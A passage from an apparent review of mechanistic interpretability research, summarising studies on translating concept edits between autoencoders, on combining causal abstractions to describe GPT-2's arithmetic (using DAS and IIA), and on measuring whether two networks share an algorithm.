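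Zaghw and colleagues also tried this on artificial data. They trained a reference autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) and ten others, and kept the five that reconstructed the data well, including the reference. They then translated changes to a concept from the reference network into the other four, block by block, and the changes had nearly the intended effect. The theorem assumes that the blocks and their meanings are already correct, so it can't validate a match found by a search. It can identify pairs of matches that don't really conflict.

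Descriptions can also differ in how much detail they include. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and used DAS to look for possible intermediate results. In the first four layers, they could swap each number separately. A variable for the total also had perfect IIA in every layer, including those in which the model hadn't added anything yet. If the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 5 + 6, moving all three source numbers into the base gives 15, just as moving a stored total would. The coarse description is true, but calling the subspace "the total" in an early layer would suggest that the model has already added the numbers, when swapping them one at a time shows that they are still separate.

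Between the early layers and the last, several descriptions were each partly accurate, possibly because the network is at different stages of the sum for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine the algorithms, assigning each input to the one that fits it and leaving some inputs unexplained. On this task and one in Boolean logic, the combinations explained more inputs than any single algorithm at the same level of IIA. But choosing an algorithm for each input also makes the search more flexible, so the assignment has to work on new inputs.

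Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if this happens about half the time, as it should when the models share an algorithm, and 0 if it always happens.

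Sun and Toneva tested their method on transformers they had programmed to recognise whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two counted. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, it was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different mechanisms in the two families, but Sun and Toneva relied on that work to decide which parts of the models they could safely change. Their method doesn't need a named algorithm, but it still assumes linearity, because it measures resemblance by how well a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.
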